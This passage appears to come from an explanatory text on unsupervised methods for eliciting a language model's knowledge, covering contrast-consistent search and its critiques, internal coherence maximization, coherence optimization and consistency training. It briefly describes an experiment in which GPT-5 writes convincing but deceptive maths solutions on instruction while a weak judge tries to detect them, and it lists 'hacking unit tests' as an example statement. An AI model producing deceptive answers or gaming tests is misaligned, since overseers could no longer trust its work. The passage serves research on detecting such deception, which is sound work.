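Now take any probe and any list of answers $g$ that we would like it to give. Wherever the probe already gives the desired answer, leave its scores alone. Wherever it doesn't, replace each of the two scores with one minus that score. In the notation of the theorem, the new probe is

$$p' = p \oplus (f_p \oplus g), \qquad a \oplus b = (1 - a)b + (1 - b)a,$$

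where $f_p$ is the old probe's answer. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for *exclusive or*, which for two yes-no values is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose the "Yes" text scores 0.9 and the "No" text scores 0.2, so the answer is "yes". Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to "no". The consistency term and the corrected confidence term are each 0.01 before and after the change, so the loss stays at 0.02. For any probe and any possible list of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss, so the loss by itself is no evidence that the answers are right.

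### Counting the coherent labellings

There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ yes-no questions, and all of them can satisfy the negation rule, because we can give each question's negation the opposite label. Ten questions have 1,024 labellings, of which only 11 get at least nine questions right. Burns and colleagues typically fitted a probe on 600 examples, which have about $4 \times 10^{180}$ labellings.

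Rules that connect different questions rule out some labellings. Comparing the heights of five people in pairs takes ten questions of the form "is Ann taller than Ben?". If no two people are the same height, transitivity cuts the 1,024 possible labellings to 120, one for each order. No further rule of logic can reduce this number, because the heights could have been in any of these orders. To find the right one, someone has to look at the people or use information from someone who did.

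### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The theorems prove that wrong probes exist but do not show whether training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained to predict the next token, along with T5 and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

They compared CCS with the principal component method and with *k-means*, which sorts the differences between the two halves of each pair into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

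In the first experiment, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in half the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. When applied to Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods judged the original reviews well, but accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the words were added. The principal component method and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS results split into two groups, and in many runs the probe identified the added word with 100% accuracy. These runs differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

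The effect was weaker in some settings. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the principal component method and k-means did well on Chinchilla despite the added words, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. The instruction-trained T5 was more resistant, although some of its CCS probes still learned the added word.

The second experiment used a feature more likely to appear in real datasets than "Banana" at the end of half the questions. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the researchers added a statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. The unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the tone of the review. This happened in every layer of Chinchilla that they tested. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce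 this result in Chinchilla and T5, while the instruction-trained model needed several.

It is less clear that the probes represented Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two labels in the text, each "positive" or "negative", matched. The prompt also ended with a statement that everyone copies Alice, followed by "I think it is" and one of the two labels, so agreeing with her was arguably the right way to complete that last sentence.

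In the third experiment, the task was to choose between two possible topics for a text, and half the texts were about companies. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always avoided saying "company", and it included three worked examples in which she answered correctly except when the text was about a company. Alice never stated an opinion about the text to be classified.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for company texts but did well on other topics. The principal component method and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. The instruction-trained T5 stayed accurate on both kinds of text. Ordinary T5 did poorly on the other topics even without the anti-capitalist prompt, so its results are weak evidence either way.

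This is weaker evidence than the first two experiments, and the wording makes it harder to interpret. Each text ended with a statement of what Alice says, such as "Alice says 'Choice 2'". If Alice always gives the wrong topic for companies, that statement is true when the topic is wrong. A probe that followed Alice might therefore have detected whether the completed sentence was true, even though it gave the wrong answer to the researchers' intended question. Someone using such a probe would need to know whether its output referred to the truth of the sentence or to the correct topic.

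The fourth experiment added no distracting feature. It compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The second added an instruction to take questions literally and avoid common myths. The third attributed this instruction to a Professor Smith. Earlier researchers had written the professor's prompt for another purpose.

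On Chinchilla, both longer prompts led to more accurate probes than the default, especially with k-means and the principal component method. The differences were less consistent on the other two models. Instructions like these don't change which answers are true, so a method that reliably found truth should not depend on them. A developer couldn't tell which prompt worked best without knowing the correct answers.

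### Why subtracting the averages does not help

"Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, so a probe that only detected the word would give both halves a high score, and its loss would be high. Subtracting the averages also removes the overall effect of the final label. It may therefore seem puzzling that a CCS probe could sort reviews by the added word.

This happens because the probe can use a combination of the word and the label. The first theorem shows that this combination is an exclusive or of the two features, with a high score for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and a low score for the other two combinations. Suppose one activation is 5 for "positive" and −5 for "negative", with 1 added for the two high-scoring combinations and 1 subtracted for the other two.

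| End of the text | Activation | Average for that label | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −4 | −5 | 1 |

After the subtraction, the two halves of every pair have opposite values, as the CCS loss requires. The "positive" text has the higher value in pairs with "Banana", and the "negative" text has the higher value in pairs with "Shed". The probe therefore answers "positive" for every "Banana" review, whatever the reviewer thought of the film.

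The experiment implies that Chinchilla's activations contain such a combination in a form a linear probe can read. If "Banana" only added the same amount to both texts in a pair, that amount would cancel out when the probe compared them.

Truth is also a combination of this kind. The completed text is true when "positive" follows a favourable review or "negative" follows an unfavourable one, so removing every combination that involves the label would also remove truth. A researcher who knew about the added words could subtract a separate average for each of the four endings in the table, which would remove this combination and leave truth in place. But that works only for distracting features that someone has already noticed.

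### What a linear probe can reach

The theorems allow any rule, but a linear probe must calculate its scores from activations. If nothing in a model's activations reflects whether a question contains a "z", no linear probe can apply that rule to new questions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can express a given rule or that training would find it.

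This restriction rules out few labellings of the training questions. If there are more activations than texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any set of answers, much as a straight line can pass through any two points. Llama-2-7b, for example, has 4,096 activations per layer, while 600 contrast pairs contain only 1,200 texts. A linear probe on that model may be able to produce nearly all of the $4 \times 10^{180}$ labellings.

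The restriction matters much more on new questions. Most labellings follow no pattern, so a probe fitted to one would do no better than chance on unseen questions. A probe that works on several datasets, as some of Burns and colleagues' did, must use something the model represents across tasks. The reply therefore excludes the vast majority of coherent falsehoods, including all the arbitrary ones.

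Requiring consistency doesn't exclude other features that the model represents, and the experiments show that these can include the presence of a random word. Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because they expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, which helps to predict what people write online. Even if the list were short, to choose from it researchers would need questions with known answers on which the candidates differ. Three such questions could be enough to separate eight candidates, but there would be none if the candidates differed only on questions that nobody can answer.

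The reply also changes the argument for CCS. If the activations, rather than the consistency rule, have to exclude the wrong features, CCS succeeds when truth is more prominent in the activations than those features are, which can vary with the model and the prompt. Haack's point about BonJour also applies, since the method then relies on its input as well as on coherence.

### Checks for new methods

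Farquhar and colleagues propose their modified prompts as sanity checks for any new method meant to find a model's knowledge. A tester adds a distracting feature at random and measures how often the method's answers match that feature and how often they are correct.

The first measurement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, only which word was added to each question, so it works even on questions that nobody can answer. With 400 questions, a probe unaffected by the added word would match it between about 45% and 55% of the time in 95% of tests. A match of either 80% or 20% would show that the method had found the wrong feature, because the two ends of the scale are interchangeable.

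Testers can also check whether harmless changes to the prompt alter the results, and whether a method does more than a simpler one that ignores consistency. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 68% of yes-no questions. CCS and the principal component method agreed more often than their accuracies would predict in every case Farquhar and colleagues examined, which suggests they mostly find the same feature.

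When a method fails these checks, the model may not represent the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this with a probe trained on correct labels, which did well in all their experiments. However, they tested it on its training examples, which a linear probe with thousands of weights can fit without finding a general pattern. Their plots of Chinchilla's activations are more informative. After they added "Banana" or "Shed" to each review, the activations still separated by the review's tone, but less prominently than by the added word. The model therefore still represented tone, and the unsupervised methods had found the added word instead.

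Passing the checks rules out only the features the tester thought to insert. Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with more consistency rules could avoid distractions as crude as "Banana" and "Shed". They doubt that such methods would avoid picking out the beliefs of people the model can simulate, because those beliefs can also satisfy the additional rules.

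## Can a model label its own training data by making the labels fit together?

Any set of labels can satisfy the negation rule, so contrast-consistent search works only when truth is prominent in the model's activations. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) uses the model's predictions instead. Wen and colleagues start with a list of unlabelled claims and search for the true-or-false labels that a base model can most easily predict from one another. They then *fine-tune* the base model on those labels, which means training it a little further on one task.

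They present this as an answer to the objection that many features besides truth satisfy logical rules. A language model shown 100 claims marked "true" only if they contain the letter "z" would probably predict the next label poorly. Prediction is much easier if the labels track something the model has already learned.

### Scoring a set of labels

Let $D$ be a set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. For a maths problem, the input contains the problem, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is "True" or "False". The mutual predictability of the set is

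$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the base model's probability for a label when its prompt contains all the other items and their labels. To count inconsistencies, let $c$ be 1 if two labels break a rule together and 0 if they don't:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j).$$

The overall score is

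$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues start with 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

Useless labels can satisfy either term alone. Labelling everything "True" makes every label easy to predict. If a dataset consists of mirrored comparisons, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", tossing a coin to decide which statement in each pair is "True" gives labels with no inconsistencies.

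Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one statement in each mirrored pair should be true. The table uses invented probabilities to compare four labellings.

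| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Inconsistencies | Score with $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The second labelling reverses every label in the first, so it also follows a single pattern, as if "harmless" meant "harmful". CCS can't distinguish between two such solutions, but ICM can, because the base model has partly learned what "True" and "harmless" mean and assigns the first labelling a higher probability.

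The useless labelling in the last row still has the highest score. The formula counts each clash twice, but the total penalty is only 4 points, while the more predictable labels gain almost 11. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score left many inconsistencies, so their algorithm also repairs clashes directly.

The repairs still allow some useless solutions. For maths problems and factual questions, the stated rule is that two different answers cannot both be true. Labelling every answer "False" obeys that rule and also makes the labels highly predictable.

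### Searching for the labels

A thousand claims have $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so the algorithm can't try them all. It uses a method similar to *simulated annealing*, a search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, often at first and rarely later on, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent solution. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a rule with labelled ones are up to 100 times more likely to come up.
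2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels.
3. If this creates a clash, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the score. Accept the new labels if $\Delta$ is positive. If it isn't, accept them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on. At step $n$ it is $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$, with a minimum of 0.01.

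Suppose the search on the four statements begins with a wrong label, "True" for "lying is more harmless than honesty". With invented probabilities again, say the model gives this label a probability of 0.4, for a score of −46. The algorithm picks statement 2 and labels it "True", which clashes with statement 1. It compares the two ways to fix this. Changing the new label to "False" would score −69, while changing the old one would score −22. It chooses the second option and, since −22 is better than −46, accepts it, which corrects the wrong starting label.

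Next the algorithm labels statement 4 "True". Each of the three labels now has a probability of 0.85, and the score falls slightly to −24 because each added label contributes a negative term. The algorithm has a 71% chance of accepting this change at step 2, but would have only a 28% chance of accepting an equal drop at step 200. Finally it labels statement 3 "False", which fits the pattern and raises the score to −21.

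Wen and colleagues normally begin with eight random labels. Starting with random labels on every claim often leaves the search stuck on a bad solution, and with no labels at the start, the model does little better than guess. The search seems fairly robust to a bad start, since beginning with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions.

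### Results where the answers are known

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One task was to judge whether a proposed solution to a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset was correct. Another was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses to a user request from the Alpaca dataset. They also used the blog posts from the experiment in which people guessed the author's gender with 60% accuracy.

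The table gives test accuracy after the model learned from each set of labels. The comparison labels are golden labels, except on Alpaca, where they come from crowd workers. GPT-4o is an OpenAI assistant that had already been trained extensively on human feedback. The CCS figures are for its probes, using the best layer and the better choice of which end of the probe's output range means "true".

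| Task | Comparison labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on three tasks and beat the crowd's labels on Alpaca by 2.5 points. The Alpaca result is weaker evidence about truth than the others, because each training label came from one person while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. ICM therefore predicted the majority's opinion better than individual opinions did.

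The researchers at first suspected that the results were too good to be true, so they removed the golden labels from the data file and reran the experiments. One researcher also replicated the findings with different code and another model.

They also checked whether wrong labels simply made little difference to the models. They changed some of the golden labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models shown these labels did worse than models shown ICM's, probably because ICM's mistakes fit how the model already interprets the task. This makes ICM's labels easier to learn from, but it also means the model can learn the mistakes along with the correct answers.

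Wen and colleagues tested a case where they expected ICM to fail: an invented preference for poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. ICM did no better than chance, because it can only find patterns that the model already associates with the task, and the model doesn't associate the sun with better poems.

### An assistant trained without human labels

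Wen and colleagues then used ICM to help train an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They first trained a *reward model*, which scores responses, on 5,000 pairs of responses. ICM had labelled which response in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

These texts were too long to fit in one prompt, so the researchers changed the algorithm. The new version starts with the model's guesses and divides the data into parts. It fine-tunes the model on all the parts except one, relabels that part, and repeats this for each part. Where labels clash, it keeps the one the model is most confident about.

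They trained a second assistant in the same way but with a reward model based on Anthropic's own human labels. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants about the same on average. The one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat.

The results for the reward models themselves were less favourable. Training on 5,000 ICM labels beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But compared with training on human labels for the same 5,000 pairs, ICM was only slightly better on Haiku and was worse on Sonnet. On two difficult tests, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

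Anthropic's June 2025 summary of the original version of the work reported that ICM beat human supervision for both the reward model and the assistant. Those experiments used Haiku models, so the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared a stronger model with its human-supervised counterpart. This is a concern for a method intended for models too capable for people to supervise. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human supervision once models are better than people at most of the relevant tasks, because human labels would then be less accurate than labels based on the model's existing knowledge.

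### What produces the gains?

ICM combines several techniques, some of which might work without mutual predictability. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested four simpler techniques on the same datasets. None of the four techniques calculates mutual predictability, although repeatedly using a model's own answers may raise it indirectly.

- **Random examples:** put a few claims with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of using correct labels. Four random examples raised accuracy over zero-shot answers by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.
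- **Enforced consistency:** when several answers to one maths problem conflict, mark at most one of them true, choosing the one the model is most confident about. Fine-tuning on zero-shot answers corrected in this way almost matched golden labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, but not on TruthfulQA.
- **Bootstrapping:** use the model's answers from one round as the examples in the next round's prompts. Each round brought accuracy on TruthfulQA closer to what correct examples achieved. GSM8K needed at least two rounds.
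- **Confident bootstrapping:** do the same but keep only the 64 "True" and 64 "False" answers that the model is most confident about. After several rounds, this was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

Random labels contain no information about which answers are correct. If one randomly labeled example works almost as well on Alpaca as correctly labeled examples, the model mainly needed to see the format of the task. ICM's success on Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that mutual predictability helps.

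On author gender, zero-shot answers were already good. Shrivastava and colleagues measured accuracy at about 75% zero-shot and about 78% with correct examples, a gap of only 3 points for any method to close. Wen and colleagues had reported 65% and 80%. Part of the difference between the two sets of results may come from a stray space at the end of the prompts in the ICM code. Llama normally treats a space as the beginning of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in a space is unusual input, and removing the space improved accuracy.

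A more serious concern is that, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the golden labels. Each question appears with several answers, and the rule required two answers to have the same label if their golden labels matched and different labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that is not a national capital, and it comes with several wrong cities as answers. The rule requires these to be labeled all true or all false, so if the model confidently labels one of them false, the rule gives it the correct label for the rest.

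A model that is right about each of five such answers 70% of the time, independently, would be right 84% of the time if it had to give all five the same label and chose it by majority vote. Shrivastava and colleagues think some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA may come from this leak, which would mean ICM was not fully unsupervised on the benchmark where it gained the most.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM, even though they used the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Stopping the search at its best point would require the correct answers, which someone using ICM for its intended purpose would not have. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

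The algorithm is also slow. Each time it considers a new label, it recalculates the probability of every existing one, so the computation grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

Matching golden labels is also easier with small training sets. Wen and colleagues used fewer than 3,000 examples per task, but the full GSM8K and Alpaca datasets have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on the full datasets, models trained on golden labels improved by about 10 points. The simpler methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Nobody has reported how ICM performs with that many examples.

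All these datasets are also favourable because they have roughly equal numbers of each label, clear answers, and no feature more prominent than truth. Bootstrapping and other unsupervised methods did significantly worse in harder tests, which a later section covers.

### Moral judgments

ICM finds a pattern that the model associates with the task, but it is not always clear what that pattern is. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", using Mistral-7B, OLMo2-13B and two Llama models.

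On a sample of 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models. For three of them, fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. A second test used ETHICS, a benchmark based on several moral theories. On its questions about commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% with the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% with Mistral. Accuracy improved much less on questions about which of two events is more pleasant, which ETHICS uses to test utilitarian reasoning. Mistral's accuracy on these rose from 49% to 60%.

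Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning that ICM can bring out. But the Norm Bank paper describes the dataset as a record of what participants think, rather than a standard of what is right. The ETHICS benchmark relies on English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and excludes items on which they disagreed. A model could score well on both by predicting what most such people would say, without any moral reasoning of its own. That difference may be small if morality is largely a matter of shared norms, but if most people can be wrong about morality, the benchmarks can't show whether ICM found the right answers or only the popular ones.

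Alizadeh and colleagues' third test is harder to interpret. It combines 38 human rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counts an error whenever the model fails to affirm one. The error rate was about 12% for base models and 4.1% for ICM, which they see as a reduction in social bias.

Since the expected answer is always "true", labelling every statement "true" would give a perfect score. Mutual predictability favours such uniform labelling whether or not the model is less biased. Some answers scored as errors may also be accurate, because a group may lack the right in question under some countries' laws. The models did much better when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so at least some of their failures probably concerned which rights people have rather than which they should have.

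### Coherence as joint probability

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ as the logarithm of their joint probability, which we can calculate one answer at a time:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1, a_2, \ldots).$$

Mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, while this formula conditions it only on the earlier ones. The paper illustrates its definition with a model's beliefs about which sauces someone uses, and the table gives the probability of each combination.

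| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo with fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Another sauce with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 0.35 and mayo 0.3. For fries alone, ketchup has a probability of 0.35 and mayo 0.3. A model that answered each question separately might therefore output mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries. But mayo for both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of $\log_2 0.3 = -1.74$, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

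Mayo also scores higher on mutual predictability in this example, but the two measures can give different rankings. Suppose the probability of mayo for both falls to 0.1 and each of the other four combinations rises to 0.225. Mustard and ketchup now have the higher joint probability. Mayo still scores higher on mutual predictability, because anyone who uses it for one food is certain to use it for the other. The score doesn't account for how unlikely someone is to use mayo at all. In the same way, an improbable conspiracy theory could score well if its claims all imply one another.

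Joint probability is related to *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down using the shortest code for a given set of probabilities. A set of answers with coherence $\chi$ takes about $-\chi$ bits, so mayo for both takes 1.74 bits. A thousand random yes-no answers take 1,000 bits, but a thousand answers that the model can each predict from the earlier ones with probability 0.9 take only 152. Maximising coherence therefore favours answers with a pattern the model can use to compress them. Identical labels can compress even better. If the model learns to give "True" a probability of 0.99, a thousand "True" labels take about 15 bits.

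The paper proposes searching for coherent answers with *Gibbs sampling*. The algorithm picks a question at random, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the other questions, and repeats. Under certain conditions, it eventually visits each set of answers with probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for coherence. The original sauce example doesn't meet these conditions, because the zeros stop the sampler from moving between mayo for both and the other combinations. If each zero were a tiny positive probability instead, mayo for both would come up about 30% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% with $\beta = 10$ over a long enough run.

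The paper treats several existing methods as versions of this idea. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and respond to each other, becomes Gibbs sampling with two questions. A form of bootstrapping approximates the process when $\beta$ is close to 1, where coherent answers get no extra preference. ICM maximises a related score.

### What the theorems assume

The paper's main theorems concern *semi-supervised learning*, in which some questions have correct labels and the rest don't. One theorem limits the gap between a set of answers' accuracy on the $N$ labelled questions and its accuracy overall. In a standard form, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

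$$\left|\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy on labelled questions}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $L$ is the description length in bits. The paper's own formula subtracts the term for $\delta$ instead of adding it, which would make the guarantee stronger as we demanded more certainty. This looks like a sign error, since a later proof in its appendix adds the term.

Shorter descriptions give better guarantees because there are fewer of them, so one is less likely to match the labelled questions by luck. But the guarantee is weak unless there are many labels. If someone has checked 100 of the 1,000 answers that need 152 bits, the formula allows a gap of up to 74 percentage points with 95% confidence. With no labels, as in ICM, it gives no guarantee.

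The paper responds that a pretrained model has already learned from correct samples, so maximising coherence under that model implicitly takes them into account. Part of this follows from the rules of probability, because the joint probability of old and new answers equals the probability of the old ones times the probability of the new ones given the old. The paper also conjectures, with an informal argument, that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to learning from labels with a preference for short descriptions. The argument also relies on the model's training as a source of correct labels, although training text contains many falsehoods.

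Another theorem shows that the guaranteed accuracy is highest when description length is measured with the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. That model may not give the highest actual accuracy. The theorem also applies only when $\delta$, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, is extremely small. For answers that take 152 bits, $\delta$ must be far below $2^{-152}$, or about 1 in $10^{46}$. With $\delta = 2^{-1520}$, for example, the guaranteed accuracy stays below zero until there are more than 3,000 labelled questions. The paper acknowledges that requiring such a small $\delta$ is a strong assumption.

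The theorems also require the joint probability to be the same whatever order the questions come in. This holds for an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. It holds at best approximately for language models, because their probabilities change when the examples in their prompts are reordered.

### The small experiments

In the most striking experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult maths problems and, when told to, convincing but incorrect ones. The researchers grouped about five related problems at a time and used a tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge the solutions. The tiny model gave the deceptive solutions *higher* probabilities when it read them separately. But the honest solutions did better on a measure of how much each group's joint probability exceeded what the separate probabilities would predict:

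$$\log_2 \frac{P(a_1, \ldots, a_5)}{P(a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_5)}.$$

This is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence. The experiment suggests that a weak judge can detect some deception by comparing answers it can't assess individually. However, the theorems concern joint probability, which is the numerator of Shogenji's measure. The deceptive solutions had higher separate probabilities, so they may also have had a higher joint probability. The experiment therefore supports a different measure from the one in the theorems. The paper notes that it is unclear whether the measure would detect deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training.

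A second experiment used Gibbs sampling to improve a small Llama assistant's answers to 100 GSM8K problems. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Runs peaked at 45.9% on average, typically around round 20, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with ordinary prompting, though the two tests were set up differently. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect ability that a better prompt would have shown immediately.

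The researchers had to modify the sampler to get these results. It sometimes collapsed when it drew new answers using only the current ones, and they suspect it was moving towards answers with high coherence and low accuracy. They fixed this by drawing half of the new answers as if from the original prompt.

The third experiment tested which kind of model measures coherence best. It compared coherence scores for eight models' answers with those models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the response they prefer. As the models used to score coherence got larger, the match between scores and ratings improved most for base models and least for chat models. The paper describes this as agreement between coherence and truthfulness, but people can vote for a response because it is pleasant or well written.

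Coherence can favor a pattern other than truth when truth is not the most prominent one. In a further test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which made the answers more alike but no better as explanations. An answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this example because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other versions gave weaker results in the same direction.

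### Is joint plausibility the same as truth?

The paper argues that a liar can make one answer plausible, but that making answers to many related questions jointly plausible is "equivalent to actually being truthful". According to the paper, a liar has to avoid the facts that would expose each lie, so a set of lies looks strange beside answers to related questions. The paper also argues that its method would not settle on a coherent falsehood such as a conspiracy theory, because claims that contradict the training data start with a low probability.

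None of the theorems proves that joint plausibility is equivalent to truth. They measure plausibility with a model's probabilities, and the guarantee depends on the probability that model assigns to the correct answers taken together. The paper suggests using different models to favour answers that are easy to read or that match human values. If changing the model changes which answers are most coherent, joint plausibility and truth can't be the same for every model.

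Suppose a model gives a popular myth about some event a probability of 60% and the true account 40%, and each account determines the answers to ten related questions. A method that chose between them with probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi}$, with $\beta = 10$, would choose the myth about 98% of the time, so seeking coherence would make the model's answers worse. Adding ten more questions would not help if the myth's answers to them fit together as well as the true ones.

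Related questions do help when they connect the myth to facts the model predicts more accurately. Suppose a new question concerns a physical trace of the event, and the probability the model assigns to the answer that fits the truth, given the truth, is twice the probability it assigns to the answer that fits the myth, given the myth. Three independent questions of this kind would turn odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the myth into odds of more than 5 to 1 against it. The method would then favour the truth, as intended. But if the model learned to predict those traces from text by people who believed the myth, the extra questions could favour the myth instead.

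## Does training a model to be consistent make it more truthful?

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on labels that fit together, which trains the model to give coherent answers. Developers can also directly reward agreement across logically related statements, different wordings of a question or repeated samples of an answer. Such training usually makes a model more consistent, but its effect on accuracy depends largely on which answer the model changes when two conflict.

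Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, express many of these methods as a single training objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ rewards good answers to individual questions. The function $\phi$ scores a group of questions $x$ and answers $y$ together, for example 0 if the answers obey a consistency constraint and −1 if they break it. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Pres and colleagues warn against rewarding consistency alone, because a model can avoid contradictions by answering too cautiously. They would combine it with training on correct answers or human ratings, or keep the model close to its starting point. Developers can train on correct answers only for questions that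 somebody can mark.

### Repairing contradictions with a solver

Most early attempts to make models more consistent changed their training and improved accuracy only slightly or not at all. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) instead left the model unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards. It stored the model's yes-no answers about animals and plants, along with the model's confidence in each, and added rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A solver then looked for the way to settle the conflicts with the smallest total penalty (a *weighted MaxSAT* problem). The penalty for changing an answer is the model's confidence in that answer, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight.

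Suppose a model accepts "a pine is a plant" with confidence 0.9, "a pine is a tree" with 0.8 and "a pine is a vertebrate" with 0.7. Two rules, each with a weight of 1, require every tree to be a plant and no plant to be a vertebrate.

| Statements the solver rejects | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plant | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
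| Plant and tree | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

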